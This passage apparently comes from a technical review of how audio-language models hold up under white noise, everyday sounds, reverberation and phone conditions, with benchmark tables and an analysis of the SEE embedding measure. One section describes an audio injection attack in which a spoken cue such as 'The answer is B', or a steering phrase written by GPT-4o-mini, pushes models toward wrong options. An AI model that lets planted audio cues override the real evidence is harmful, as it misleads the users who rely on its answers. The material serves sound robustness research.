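Refusals complicate the comparison between models. Audio Flamingo 3 declined none of the clean questions and still picked an option at −20 dB, so every point it lost came from a wrong choice. Qwen3-Omni declined 13.0% of the MMAR questions on clean audio and may have declined more in noise. Mousavi and colleagues give refusal rates for clean audio, silence and −20 dB, but not for the two levels in the table, so we can't tell how much of the 11.8-point drop came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

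The last column also helps in interpreting the original sweep. Averaged over the nine rows, noise changed 19% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. The same team also shuffled the answer options on clean recordings so that no option kept its position, which changed 22% of the answers but lowered accuracy by only half a point. Evidently, the answers to about a fifth of these questions are unstable, and almost any disturbance changes them. Reordering the options produces gains and losses that nearly cancel, but noise produces more losses than gains because it makes the evidence worse. A curve that tracks agreement with the clean answers mixes this instability with real damage. If mild noise is enough to trigger the instability, the curve has already dropped at 20 dB and may look flat from there to 0 dB.

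### Spoken questions with no options

MMAU, MMAR and SAKURA all give the model a written question. The sweep closest to how people use a voice assistant is by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *TELEVAL*, China Telecom's large test of spoken interaction in Chinese. They translated 300 general-knowledge questions from English, had a synthesiser read them aloud, and added recorded white noise at six levels from 20 dB to −5 dB. The model heard only the noisy question, with no written prompt about the task and no answer options. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of several accepted strings. All the open models used greedy decoding.

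Li and colleagues tested eleven open models on the whole sweep. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them and the average for all eleven.

| SNR | Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | MiMo-Audio | Freeze-Omni | SpeechGPT-2.0 | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0 | 58.7 | 71.0 | 79.3 | 57.7 | 36.3 | 58.5 |
| 20 dB | 58.3 | 59.0 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 | 39.7 | 57.8 |
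| 15 dB | 57.3 | 57.0 | 67.0 | 75.3 | 51.7 | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| 10 dB | 57.3 | 55.0 | 67.0 | 74.7 | 48.0 | 22.0 | 53.8 |
| 5 dB | 55.0 | 54.7 | 67.0 | 73.0 | 43.7 | 12.7 | 51.1 |
| 0 dB | 53.3 | 45.3 | 58.7 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 3.7 | 42.2 |
| −5 dB | 39.3 | 39.3 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 29.7 |

On average, accuracy falls by 2 or 3 points with each 5 dB step from 20 to 5 dB, by 9 points from 5 to 0 dB, and by 12 points over the next step. At 0 dB, ten of the eleven models had lost more than 10 points, while Baichuan-Omni-1.5 had lost 4.7. For spoken questions, the plateau therefore ends at about 5 dB for most models.

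The results also help interpret the pooled figures in *AnchorPrompt*. On these questions, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 3.7 points at 10 dB and 13.3 at 0 dB, and Qwen3-Omni lost 4.0 and 12.3. For both models, the loss at 0 dB is roughly one and a half times the average loss across the two noise levels. If the same ratio held for written questions, Qwen3-Omni would have lost about 18 points on MMAR at 0 dB. This is a guess, since it applies a ratio from one task to another, but it falls well within the limits above.

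A few scores are slightly higher with noise than without. Each of the 300 questions counts for a third of a percentage point. Qwen2.5-Omni's gain at 20 dB is one question, and the largest gain at any level of white noise is ten questions, for SpeechGPT-2.0. The kind of variation that comes from shuffling the answer options is enough to explain gains of this size. Li and colleagues suggest instead that disturbances to the sound mostly cause small variations in the vectors that reach the language model and barely affect the meaning.

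Some of the questions ask about well-known facts, so they may be easy to reconstruct from a few words. Accuracy would probably fall at lower noise levels for requests that depend on an unfamiliar name or a number. The speech is also synthetic, and every sentence is complete and clearly pronounced.

### Why the curve has this shape

The sweeps have a common pattern of a plateau, a steep fall and, when they go far enough, a floor. A simple formula describes it:

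$$A(s) = f + (a - f)\,H(s)$$

Here *A*(*s*) is the accuracy at an SNR of *s*, *a* is the accuracy on clean audio, and *f* is the accuracy when the recording is useless. *H*(*s*) is the share of the audio's contribution that survives, from 1 in quiet to 0 when nothing is audible. None of these studies fitted such a formula, and real models can deviate from it, but it separates several things that a single accuracy figure combines.

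The plateau exists because speech carries more information than a listener needs. At 20 dB, steady hiss covers only the faintest sounds, such as the end of an "f" or the pause before a "t". A listener can usually identify the word from its other sounds, and the rest of the sentence helps when they can't. Language models are especially good at filling in missing words this way. But each question has some level of noise at which the remaining clues are no longer enough, and *H*(*s*) falls fastest where many questions reach that point together. Once the noise covers several neighbouring words, each one is harder to guess because the words around it are missing too. People run into the same limit. In the listening experiment in babble, predictable words lost their clear advantage at −5 dB.

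The fall in accuracy also looks more sudden on the decibel scale than it would on a scale of noise power. Lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 0 to −10 dB adds a hundred times as much noise power as lowering it from 20 to 10 dB.

How low accuracy can fall depends on the test format. If a model can't hear the question and has no answer options, its score can fall to zero, as SpeechGPT-2.0's did at −5 dB. With four options, guessing should keep the score near 25%. *The World is Not Mono* (2026), which trains a model to tell where sounds come from, tested this by replacing the recordings entirely with Gaussian noise. Two versions of the model scored 23.0% and 25.8% on 500 four-option questions.

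However, a model's lowest accuracy can be above or below chance. In the test by Foo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni gets 48.7% of MMAU right with no audio at all, because the wording reveals so much about the answers. A model that declines to answer can score below chance. At −20 dB, Qwen2.5-Omni picked an option on only 19.5% of the MMAR questions, so it can't have got more than 19.5% right.

The floor has a large effect on how robust a model appears. Suppose that a model scores 75% on clean audio and that noise destroys a fifth of what the audio contributes, so *H* is 0.8:

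| Type of question | Floor | Accuracy with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0% | 60% | 15 points |
| Four options, uninformative wording | 25% | 65% | 10 points |
| Four options, revealing wording | 49% | about 70% | about 5 points |

The model recognizes the speech equally badly in all three cases. This is probably one reason accuracy clearly falls on spoken questions at noise levels where it still looks fairly stable on written multiple-choice questions. Another is that the noise in the spoken test covers the question itself.

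The drop in accuracy also depends on which sound the model needs to hear. Many MMAR clips are mixtures of sounds, and the experimenters scale the noise to the recording as a whole. If the answer depends on a faint sound 15 dB below the clip's average level, that sound's own SNR is −15 dB when the stated SNR is 0 dB. The two Qwen models fit this explanation, since they lost the most accuracy on MMAR. Audio Flamingo 3 doesn't, since it lost more on SAKURA, so how hard a question set becomes under noise also depends on the model.

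Models with different clean accuracy can be compared by the SNR at which each loses half of its clean score. The *TELEVAL* questions suit this comparison because their floor is close to zero. Interpolating between the tested levels gives about 8 dB for SpeechGPT-2.0, −1 dB for Freeze-Omni, −2 dB for LLaMA-Omni2, −3 dB for GLM-4-Voice and between −3 and −4 dB for MiniCPM-o 2.6. The noise that halved SpeechGPT-2.0's score was therefore about an eighth as powerful as the noise that halved Freeze-Omni's. The other six models still had more than 60% of their clean score at −5 dB.

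A model's accuracy on clean speech doesn't reliably predict how far it will fall in noise. Baichuan-Omni-1.5, Freeze-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6 all scored about 58% on clean speech, but at 0 dB they scored 53%, 31% and 41%. The strongest models on clean speech tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy. MiMo-Audio kept 82% of its score at 0 dB, compared with 61% for LLaMA-Omni2. Even so, MiMo-Audio lost 14 points, three times as many as Baichuan-Omni-1.5, though it still gave more correct answers. The eleven models differ in their encoders, training data and language models, so the comparison doesn't show which of these makes a model robust to noise.

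### Closed models, and judgements that stay the same

Much less evidence exists on commercial models. The most optimistic result comes from *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether audio-language models can replace people as judges of speech. The team took written chatbot conversations that people had already compared and had a synthesiser read the competing responses aloud. GPT-4o-Audio, OpenAI's audio model at the time, listened to two responses and chose the better one or called a tie. The team then added white Gaussian noise in steps and counted how many decisions stayed the same.

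At 1 dB, the lowest level that Manakul and colleagues discuss, GPT-4o-Audio kept 85% of its "chosen" judgements, 93% of its "not chosen" judgements and 73% of its ties. They would expect 33% if the noise had wiped out the speech completely, and they conclude that the model strongly resists noise.

Noise is less likely to change a model's judgement than to make it answer a question incorrectly, partly because a judgement can stay the same without being right. Comparing two long responses also doesn't depend on any particular word, so a model can miss half a sentence and still notice that one speaker gave a fuller explanation, while a factual question may depend on a single name.

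Models can also base their judgements on cues that noise leaves intact. Manakul and colleagues found that every model they tested preferred the longer response when people had rated the two as equal, and white noise doesn't hide how long a recording is. GPT-4o-Audio also favoured whichever response came first. Its decision stayed the same in 89.8% of cases when the order was swapped, so the order seems to have decided most of the remaining cases. Both biases would carry over from the clean test to the noisy one, where they would look like robustness to noise.

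For the same reason, 33% may be too low a baseline. It assumes that a model picks each of the three outcomes equally often when noise masks all the speech. Suppose a judge chooses the first response in 50% of clean comparisons, the second in 30% and a tie in 20%. If it always chose the first response when the speech was masked, half of its judgements would stay the same. Testing the judge on noise alone would give the actual baseline.

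The same model did worse in *TELEVAL*. Li and colleagues tested the December 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio on the 300 spoken questions under eleven kinds of corruption, each at an extreme setting. Its score fell from 68.3% on clean speech to an average of 38.8% across the corruptions, a loss of 29.5 points. None of the eleven open models lost as many points, although SpeechGPT-2.0 and Freeze-Omni lost a larger share of their clean scores. This result is compatible with the earlier one because the average covers distortion, dropped packets and competing voices as well as noise at −5 dB, and the questions are in Chinese. But it suggests that the model's steady verdicts at 1 dB are weak evidence of whether it would answer a question correctly in a noisy place.

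*MMSU* (2025) has 5,000 four-option questions about speech, from the meaning of a pun to the stress on a syllable. It added Gaussian noise at half the amplitude of the original recording in one experiment and at the same amplitude in another. If amplitude here means the root-mean-square level, these are signal-to-noise ratios of about 6 dB and 0 dB. Accuracy dropped only slightly for all the models, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni were the most stable.

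The paper takes this as evidence that the models really use the audio. That inference is doubtful, because a model that barely used the audio would also lose little accuracy. Accuracy on part of the test also has little room to fall. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 79.8% on the reasoning questions but only 42.5% on the perception questions, which make up just over half of the set. Guessing would score about 25%. Even a large loss on the questions the model can answer would look modest once averaged with those it mostly guesses.

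Nobody appears to have published a white-noise sweep of a closed voice model released in 2026. One of the nearest tests, *τ-Voice* (2026), gave commercial voice agents tasks in areas such as retail and telecoms. The best provider completed 51% of them with studio-quality audio and 38% under realistic conditions, but those conditions combined background noise with varied accents and natural turn-taking, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from noise. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. For most providers, switching from text to clean speech lowered completion more than adding the realistic conditions did.

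*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scripted conversations between several people. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion in 66.8% of the English cases, but this fell to 19.8% when the decisive facts came only from background speech that overlapped with the main conversation. These cases don't show how the model would cope with hiss at 0 dB, because the interference is other people's speech and the model must also work out who said what and what to do about it.

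## Which kinds of noise do the most harm?

A voice speaking a wrong answer does by far the most damage of the sounds that experimenters have mixed into recordings. In one set of tests, it lowered three models' accuracy five to eight times as much as white noise did at 10 and 0 dB. Among sounds without a message, steady noise seems to do more harm than intermittent noise, but this is less certain because the main comparison of everyday sounds left their loudness unclear.

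### Why sounds at the same SNR do different damage

The SNR ignores which frequencies the noise occupies, when it occurs and whether it contains words.

An engine rumble below 100 Hz can have as much power as the speech and hide almost none of it, because most of the cues that distinguish words are at higher frequencies. White noise spreads its power evenly across frequencies. In a recording with 16,000 samples per second, which can hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half of that power is above 4,000 Hz, where speech is weak but much of the sound of an "s" or "f" lies. The difference in harm between types of noise can be small in practice. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a study of spoken messages between robots, tested Whisper on synthetic speech at 5 dB. Whisper got 7.9% of the characters wrong in Gaussian noise, 9.2% in pink noise and 8.6% in brown noise, although pink noise has more of its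 power at low frequencies than white noise, and brown noise has even more.

Timing also matters, because short bursts of noise, however loud, leave clean speech between them, while continuous rain leaves none.

Background voices cover the same frequencies as the target speech and rise and fall at a similar rate. An encoder trained to find speech may also pick up the wrong voice. Recordings of babble can differ from one another too. *Read My Lips* (2026), which combines speech recognition with lip reading, compares babble from several sources by matching the word error rate of the noisy input. It argues that matching the SNR would have mixed up the effect of the babble's source with the difficulty of the input.

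Intelligible words can do harm in one more way. They can change an answer without hiding any of the original sound.

At equal SNR, no kind of noise is worst for every model. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of spoken conversation in Mandarin, used both white noise and recorded background noise at −5 dB. MiMo-Audio kept 94.3% of its clean score in white noise and 91.8% in background noise. Kimi-Audio kept less in white noise (94.0%) than in background noise (96.2%), and VITA-Audio kept nearly the same share in both. The type of question mattered much more than the type of noise. On the Chinese knowledge questions in *TELEVAL*, MiMo-Audio kept only 62% of its clean score in white noise at −5 dB, probably because factual answers more often depend on a single name.

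### RSA-Bench: pasture, weather, classroom and outdoors

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*, built more than 100,000 noisy samples from recordings of everyday sounds. They grouped the sounds into four scenes:

- **Pasture:** cows, dogs, hens and sheep.
- **Extreme weather:** heavy rain, wind, thunderstorms and wind chimes.
- **Classroom:** a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking.
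- **Outdoors:** children playing, birdsong, a stream and footsteps on grass.

Each noisy sample combines speech with one to four noise clips, picked at random from a single scene and looped or cut to the length of the speech. Every clean recording has 16 noisy versions.

The six tasks were transcribing speech, recognising the speaker's emotion, recognising the speaker's gender, answering questions about a spoken passage, solving spoken maths problems and following spoken instructions. The maths and instruction tests had only 100 items each. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in every task except transcription and maths. The eleven models were Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen-Omni-Turbo, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, SALMONN, SeaLLMs-Audio, Phi-4-multimodal, MERaLiON, Step-Audio 2 mini, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and GPT-4o-mini-audio.

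The table gives results with three sounds added, calculated from the individual models' scores. The transcription row gives the median error rate, because a few models had error rates far above 100%. The other rows give average scores out of 100, and the gender row leaves out GPT-4o-mini-audio, which has no score for that task.

| Task | Clean | Classroom | Pasture | Extreme weather | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
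| Transcription (word error rate, %) | 3.9 | 18.4 | 36.6 | 46.5 | 61.6 |
| Spoken maths | 66.7 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 12.6 | 6.4 |
| Spoken instructions | 65.5 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 30.7 |
| Questions about a passage | 82.1 | 80.6 | 77.6 | 75.9 | 71.9 |
| Speaker's gender | 84.2 | 82.8 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Speaker's emotion | 48.9 | 28.7 | 25.3 | 28.1 | 26.9 |

Classroom sounds did the least harm and outdoor sounds the most in every task except emotion. Qwen3-Omni-Flash solved 72% of the maths problems with three classroom sounds, but only 18% with three outdoor sounds. On average, one outdoor sound lowered the maths score to 37.5, slightly below the score with three classroom sounds, and four outdoor sounds lowered it to 2.8.

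Zhang and colleagues conclude that "vocal-like" sounds do much more harm than mechanical noise, because they overlap with the frequencies of speech and are hard for models to filter out. Their example was background laughter in the January 2026 version and children playing in the version published in July in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of voices, though the conclusion may still be right. The outdoor scene has a stream as well as children, and running water is a continuous sound that covers many frequencies. The classroom has coughing as well as mechanical sounds, which are clicks and ticks with silence between them. None of the scenes has steady machine noise, such as an engine or a fan. Animal calls are also closer to a voice than rain is, yet the weather scene did more harm than the pasture scene in five of the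 six tasks, though by only half a point for gender.

Gaps in the noise could also explain much of this ranking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models did well with classroom noise because the speech was audible in the gaps, while rain blurs everything evenly.

Loudness is a more serious problem. The paper first defines a scaling factor for each noise clip,

$$\lambda_k = \frac{R_s}{R_{w_k}}$$

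where *R*<sub>*s*</sub> is the RMS level of the speech and *R*<sub>*w*<sub>*k*</sub></sub> that of the clip. This factor would make every clip as strong as the speech. With one to four unrelated clips, the SNR would be about 0, −3, −5 and −6 dB. But the next sentence of the paper fixes the factor at 1. Taken literally, this means that the clips kept their original levels. If so, the SNR varied from clip to clip, and the outdoor scene may have done more harm than the classroom partly because playing children are louder than a ticking clock.

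Separate results for each sound at a measured SNR would settle both questions. The samples with only one added clip already provide some of the data for this comparison.

The benchmark's other main finding is that noise harms reasoning more than perception. Models still recognised the speaker's gender in heavy noise but failed at maths. This difference may have little to do with reasoning, because one misheard number makes a maths problem unsolvable, while gender can often be judged from pitch alone. *RSA-Bench* also counts answering questions about a passage as reasoning, and scores on that task held up far better than maths scores. With four outdoor sounds added, GPT-4o-mini-audio's maths score fell from 93 to 3, but its passage score fell only from 86.6 to 79.2. A passage often gives several clues to an answer, and a model may already know some of the facts.

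The average emotion score fell from 48.9 to 30.8 when one classroom sound was added, then barely changed as more were added. The same sound raised the median word error rate only from 3.9% to 6.3%. Emotion recognition may be unusually sensitive to noise, but a large drop followed by almost no change could also mean that the clean and noisy tests differed in something besides the noise.

SALMONN's instruction score also fell only slightly, from 58.4 on clean audio to 54.6 with four outdoor sounds, which Zhang and colleagues describe as resilience. But at that noise level SALMONN solved none of the maths problems and had a word error rate above 500%, so accurate speech recognition is unlikely to explain its steady instruction score.

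### Do voices do more harm than other sounds?

The Chat-Audio Attacks benchmark compares human noise with other sounds more directly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, took 360 short English sentences from television dialogue and volunteer recordings and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud. They then added one of three kinds of audible noise:

- natural noise, such as birdsong, wind and thunder
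- industrial noise, such as car horns, machinery and collisions
- human noise, such as crowd chatter, shouting and laughter

They adjusted the volume by ear so that the speech remained clear and did not report an SNR. In a separate condition, they added a loud tone outside the range of human hearing (15 Hz or 22,000 Hz).

One measure compares the meaning of a model's responses to the clean and noisy versions of a sentence, with 1 as the maximum similarity. LLaMA-Omni scored 0.64 with natural noise, 0.62 with industrial noise and 0.51 with human noise. Human noise also changed the responses of SALMONN and Gemini 1.5 Pro the most, though by smaller margins. Qwen2-Audio's scores for the three kinds of noise were within 0.01 of each other. GPT-4o's responses changed least with human noise, with a similarity of 0.37 compared with 0.33 and 0.27 for the other two kinds.

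This is weak evidence that voices are worse. Each sentence received only one of the three kinds of noise, so the comparison is also between different sentences. Some of the change also has nothing to do with sound. GPT-4o's responses were even less similar with the inaudible 22,000 Hz tone, at 0.28, than with crowd noise. Yang and colleagues don't report how similar the responses from two clean runs would be. They judged that GPT-4o resisted the attacks best overall, but they based this on other measures, in which people or GPT-4o itself rated the responses.

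Other tests give mixed results on whether voices are worse. In *VCB Bench* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, background voice announcements had a relatively mild effect, while echo and an unstable signal did the most harm.

Babble affects some systems more than others. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that in babble at 0 dB, one pipeline with Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 points across several tasks, while the end-to-end models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them. On the sentiment task, Gemini led this pipeline by 2.0 points with clean audio but trailed it by 5.6 in babble. The experiment tested only babble, so it can't show whether traffic noise at 0 dB would have had the same effect.

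### A voice that gives the wrong answer

A competing voice adds energy to the recording and may also add information. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, separated these two effects on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. They left the pictures unchanged and added one of five sounds to the soundtrack. A weak cue named only the letter of a wrong option, as in "The answer is B", and a strong cue read out the option's full text. The last sound was a phrase of up to ten words that GPT-4o-mini wrote to steer the model towards the wrong option.

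| Added sound | Qwen2.5-Omni: accuracy lost (points) | Qwen2.5-Omni: chose the target (%) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: accuracy lost (points) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: chose the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.3 | 16.0 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Random speech | 0.4 | 17.1 | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| Weak cue | 5.9 | 23.2 | 12.9 | 33.5 |
| Strong cue | 28.8 | 64.0 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Cue written by GPT-4o-mini | 37.8 | 81.8 | 37.1 | 61.4 |

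A negative loss is a small gain. Random speech had almost no effect, so the losses from the cues were caused by their words rather than by the presence of a second voice. Random noise may still do harm in other settings. These questions came with video, which gave the models a second source of evidence, and noise can do little damage to an answer that doesn't depend on the sound.

The voice also misled newer and larger models. When it read out a wrong option, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on WorldSense fell from 69.3% to 37.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 67.1% to 51.7%. The voice did less harm to these models on MMA-Bench, another question set, where it only named a wrong object. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost just 2.3 points there on questions about the sound. PandaGPT, an older open model, lost almost nothing on WorldSense, but Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute this to poor speech recognition, which would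 have kept it from understanding the voice.

The voice changed many answers even when it was quiet, though it changed more when it was loud. Chen and Ghadiyaram asked 16 people to listen at several volumes. At a quarter of the voice's original amplitude, listeners noticed it in about 70% of their ratings but understood every word in only 4%. At that volume, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the target on 32.3% of the questions, up from 18.3% with the voice muted. At twice the original amplitude, it chose the target on 54.7%.

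Mousavi and colleagues found equally large effects without any video. When the synthetic voice in their faithfulness study repeated a wrong answer, the accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning variant on SAKURA's animal questions fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly more robust.

Mousavi and colleagues also tested a voice that spoke the correct answer. On the animal questions, Audio Flamingo 3's reasoning stayed close to its reasoning on clean audio, with an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.04 when the voice gave a wrong answer. On the emotion questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's average rating was low in both cases, at 2.88 with the correct answer and 2.49 with a wrong one. This may be because a synthetic voice has its own emotional tone, which adds conflicting evidence even when the words are right.

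On the same SAKURA questions, the wrong spoken answer in the *AnchorPrompt* experiments did more harm than white noise. It lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 29.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni, from 73.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-Omni and from 68.2% to 21.8% for Audio Flamingo 3, losses of 36, 33 and 46 points. White noise at 10 and 0 dB had lowered the same models' accuracy by 7, 4 and 7 points. Mousavi and colleagues didn't use spoken answers on MMAU or MMAR, because an added word could change the content those questions ask about. On SAKURA, a voice that says "crow" over a barking dog doesn't change which animal is in the original recording.

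Background voices no longer steer models when their words are unintelligible. *Hearing is Believing?* compared café noise with forest noise at matched volumes and found no consistent difference in how readily models gave in to a user's pressure.

An attacker can also compute noise that steers a model without containing any words, so Luo and colleagues treat robustness to such attacks separately from robustness to ordinary noise.

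### Reverberation

Reverberation adds no new content, but it can do as much harm as moderate white noise. Mousavi and colleagues tested unmodified models on audio with a reverberation time of one second. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, with its losses from white noise at 10 and 0 dB in brackets.

| Model | SAKURA | MMAU | MMAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.5 (7.1) | 5.3 (5.6) | 7.4 (8.0) |
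| Qwen3-Omni | 4.3 (4.1) | 4.4 (7.6) | 6.3 (11.8) |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 11.3 (6.8) | 3.9 (1.9) | 5.8 (4.0) |

The losses from reverberation range from about 4 to 11 points and average 6.4, almost exactly the same as for white noise, but the models rank differently. Audio Flamingo 3 lost more to reverberation than to noise on all three question sets, while Qwen3-Omni lost much less to reverberation than to noise on MMAU and MMAR. A test with white noise alone would make Audio Flamingo 3 look more robust than it would be in a large, bare room.

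Two benchmarks of spoken conversation give very different results for reverberation and echo. In *VocalBench-zh*, a reverberation time of three seconds lowered the scores of MiMo-Audio, Kimi-Audio and VITA-Audio by only 1 to 1.5% relative to clean speech. In *VCB Bench*, echo halved the score of Step-Audio 2 mini, from 76 to 38.

The tests use different models and questions, but the strength of the reflections may matter too. Reverberation time doesn't measure how loud the reflections are compared with the voice. In a church, someone close to the microphone can sound clear while someone across the room is hard to understand, although the reverberation time is the same. An echo may also differ from ordinary reverberation because, if it arrives late enough, it repeats whole syllables over the next words instead of blurring them.

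### Noise in a phone call

Real calls combine noise with other difficulties. *τ-Voice* simulated customers who called a voice agent to return a product, change a flight or fix a phone plan. It tested one agent each from Google, OpenAI and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026. The agents completed 31 to 51% of the 278 tasks with clean audio and 26 to 38% under realistic conditions.

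The realistic calls had street or indoor noise, callers with a range of accents, interruptions, coughs, dropped packets and muffled speech. The "clean" calls also had telephone compression and the narrow frequency range of a phone line, so these can't explain the difference between the two conditions. The background noise was mild, with an average SNR of about 15 dB. Louder bursts, such as a car horn or a barking dog, came about once a minute, at SNRs between 10 and −5 dB.

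For the 114 retail tasks, the experimenters also added the difficulties separately. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Noise only | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| Accents only | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking only | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All together | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

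Noise had the smallest average effect, at 4 points, compared with 10 for accents and 7 for turn-taking. The "noise only" condition also included dropped packets and muffling, so noise alone may have had an even smaller effect. Four points is four or five tasks out of 114, and xAI's agent scored 4 points higher with interruptions than without, which suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance.

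A small loss at this level is consistent with the white-noise sweeps. At 15 dB, the eleven open models in *TELEVAL* lost an average of 2.4 points. The test therefore shows that accents and interruptions can matter more than mild noise, but it doesn't show how an agent would cope if the caller stood next to a busy road.

Misheard names and email addresses did the most harm in the calls. Agents often had to confirm a customer's identity first, and they failed to transcribe these details even when the caller spelled them out letter by letter. Without the right name, the agent couldn't open the account, so the rest of the task failed too.

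## What does a model do with speech it can no longer hear clearly?

An audio-language model usually still answers when noise obscures the speech. Noise changes the vectors that the encoder produces, and the projector passes the change to the language model. The language model then builds its answer from the remaining evidence in the audio and from its language prior, which is what it would predict from its text training and the question without the sound. The prior often restores a word that the noise covered, but it can also supply a word that nobody spoke, and both look equally fluent in the output.

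### How far noise moves the encoder's output

*SEE* uses cosine similarity to compare three open models' internal vectors for clean and noisy versions of the same recordings. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The table gives the results for speech recordings.

| SNR | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Step-Audio 2 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
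| 30 dB | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 20 dB | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 10 dB | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 0 dB | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| −10 dB | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The vectors start to move at noise levels where accuracy barely changes. Across models, larger movement doesn't mean a larger loss either. At −10 dB, MiniCPM-o's vectors had moved furthest, yet it gave the same answer as it did for clean audio on 80% of the speech questions, compared with 73% for Step-Audio 2 mini, whose vectors had moved least. Each encoder arranges its vectors differently, so a similarity of 0.8 between clean and noisy vectors can mean a harmless change in one model and a confused word in another.

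The projector receives only the shifted vectors and has no clean version to compare them with. If its training included noisy speech, it may have learned to ignore some of the shift. The experiment measured only the vectors inside the encoder and the final answers, so this account of what happens between them is inferred from the architecture.

### Signal Embedding Energy

Cosine similarity requires a clean copy of the recording, which a voice assistant in a noisy kitchen doesn't have. Signal Embedding Energy, the measure that gives *SEE* its name, needs only the noisy recording and some earlier calibration. It estimates how much of the encoder's output lies in directions that are typical of noise and rare in clean recordings. The procedure has five steps:

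1. Run the encoder on a set of clean recordings and on a set of recordings that contain only noise. At each layer, average the vectors over time, so that each recording gives one vector per layer.
2. Find the first layer at which the clean and noise vectors are both further apart and more similar in overall direction than they are on average across layers. Use that layer and all later ones. For Qwen2.5-Omni, this means layer 23 of the encoder onwards.
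3. At each of these layers, apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few directions that account for most of a set of vectors. Do this separately for the clean set and the noise set.
4. Discard every main noise direction whose cosine similarity with any main clean direction is 0.1 or more. The remaining directions form the matrix **Q**.
5. For a new recording, calculate what share of each vector's squared length lies along **Q**, and average the shares over time and over layers.

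For one layer ℓ, the last step is

$$\mathrm{SEE}_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert \mathbf{a}_{\ell,t}\,\mathbf{Q}_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{a}_{\ell,t}\rVert^2}$$

where **a**<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the layer's vector at moment *t* and *T* is the number of moments. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If a vector has a squared length of 400, and the part of it along the noise directions has a squared length of 8, its share is 0.02, or 2%. The published scores are mostly between 0.3 and 11. A share can't exceed 1, so these are presumably percentages.

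On music questions, Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 0.35 on clean audio to 2.46 in white noise at −10 dB. If these are percentages, less than 3% of the vectors' energy lay in the noise directions even when the noise had ten times the power of the recording. One reason for such a small share is probably that step 4 leaves out any effect of noise that resembles a real sound. If noise moves the vectors for "fifteen" closer to those for "fifty", the meaning changes, but the shift lies along speech directions and adds little to the score.

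Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.02 in noise when the experimenters used only the first third of the encoder, compared with 1.97 when they used the layers that the procedure selects. They found few usable noise directions in the early layers, which suggests that the encoder separates noise from other sound only towards its end.

### What does a correlation of 0.98 mean?

*SEE* tested Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Step-Audio 2 mini on multiple-choice questions about music, environmental sound and speech (300 each), and on transcribing 100 recordings, with noise added at seven levels from 30 dB to −10 dB. For each model and task, it compared the average Signal Embedding Energy with how well the model's output held up relative to its output on the clean recording. The correlations ranged from −0.96 to −1.00. The published abstract gives the correlation with performance as 0.98, without the minus sign.

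This strong correlation is less impressive because noise drives both quantities. As the noise gets louder, the score rises and the agreement falls, and any two quantities that change steadily over a handful of noise levels will correlate strongly. Even the signal-to-noise ratio, which contains no information about the model, correlates at 0.93 with Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy across the six noisy conditions in *TELEVAL*. The correlation between the score and the agreement also uses averages at each noise level, so it doesn't show that the score can identify which of 300 questions the model will get wrong at 0 dB, which someone would need to know to warn a user.

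A better test of cause and effect is to change the Signal Embedding Energy score and check whether the answers change too. Subtracting the noise directions from Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder output lowered its score on speech questions at −10 dB from 1.63 to 0.01, far below the clean level of 0.66. Yet agreement with its answers on clean audio rose only from 77.7% to 78.3%. On music questions, a conventional wavelet filter lowered the score from 2.46 to 0.39, almost the clean level, but agreement fell from 76.0% to 67.7%. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use what it receives.

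*SEE* offers a sensible explanation for the small recovery. Subtraction can remove the bias that noise adds to the vectors, but it can't restore the speech detail that noise destroys.

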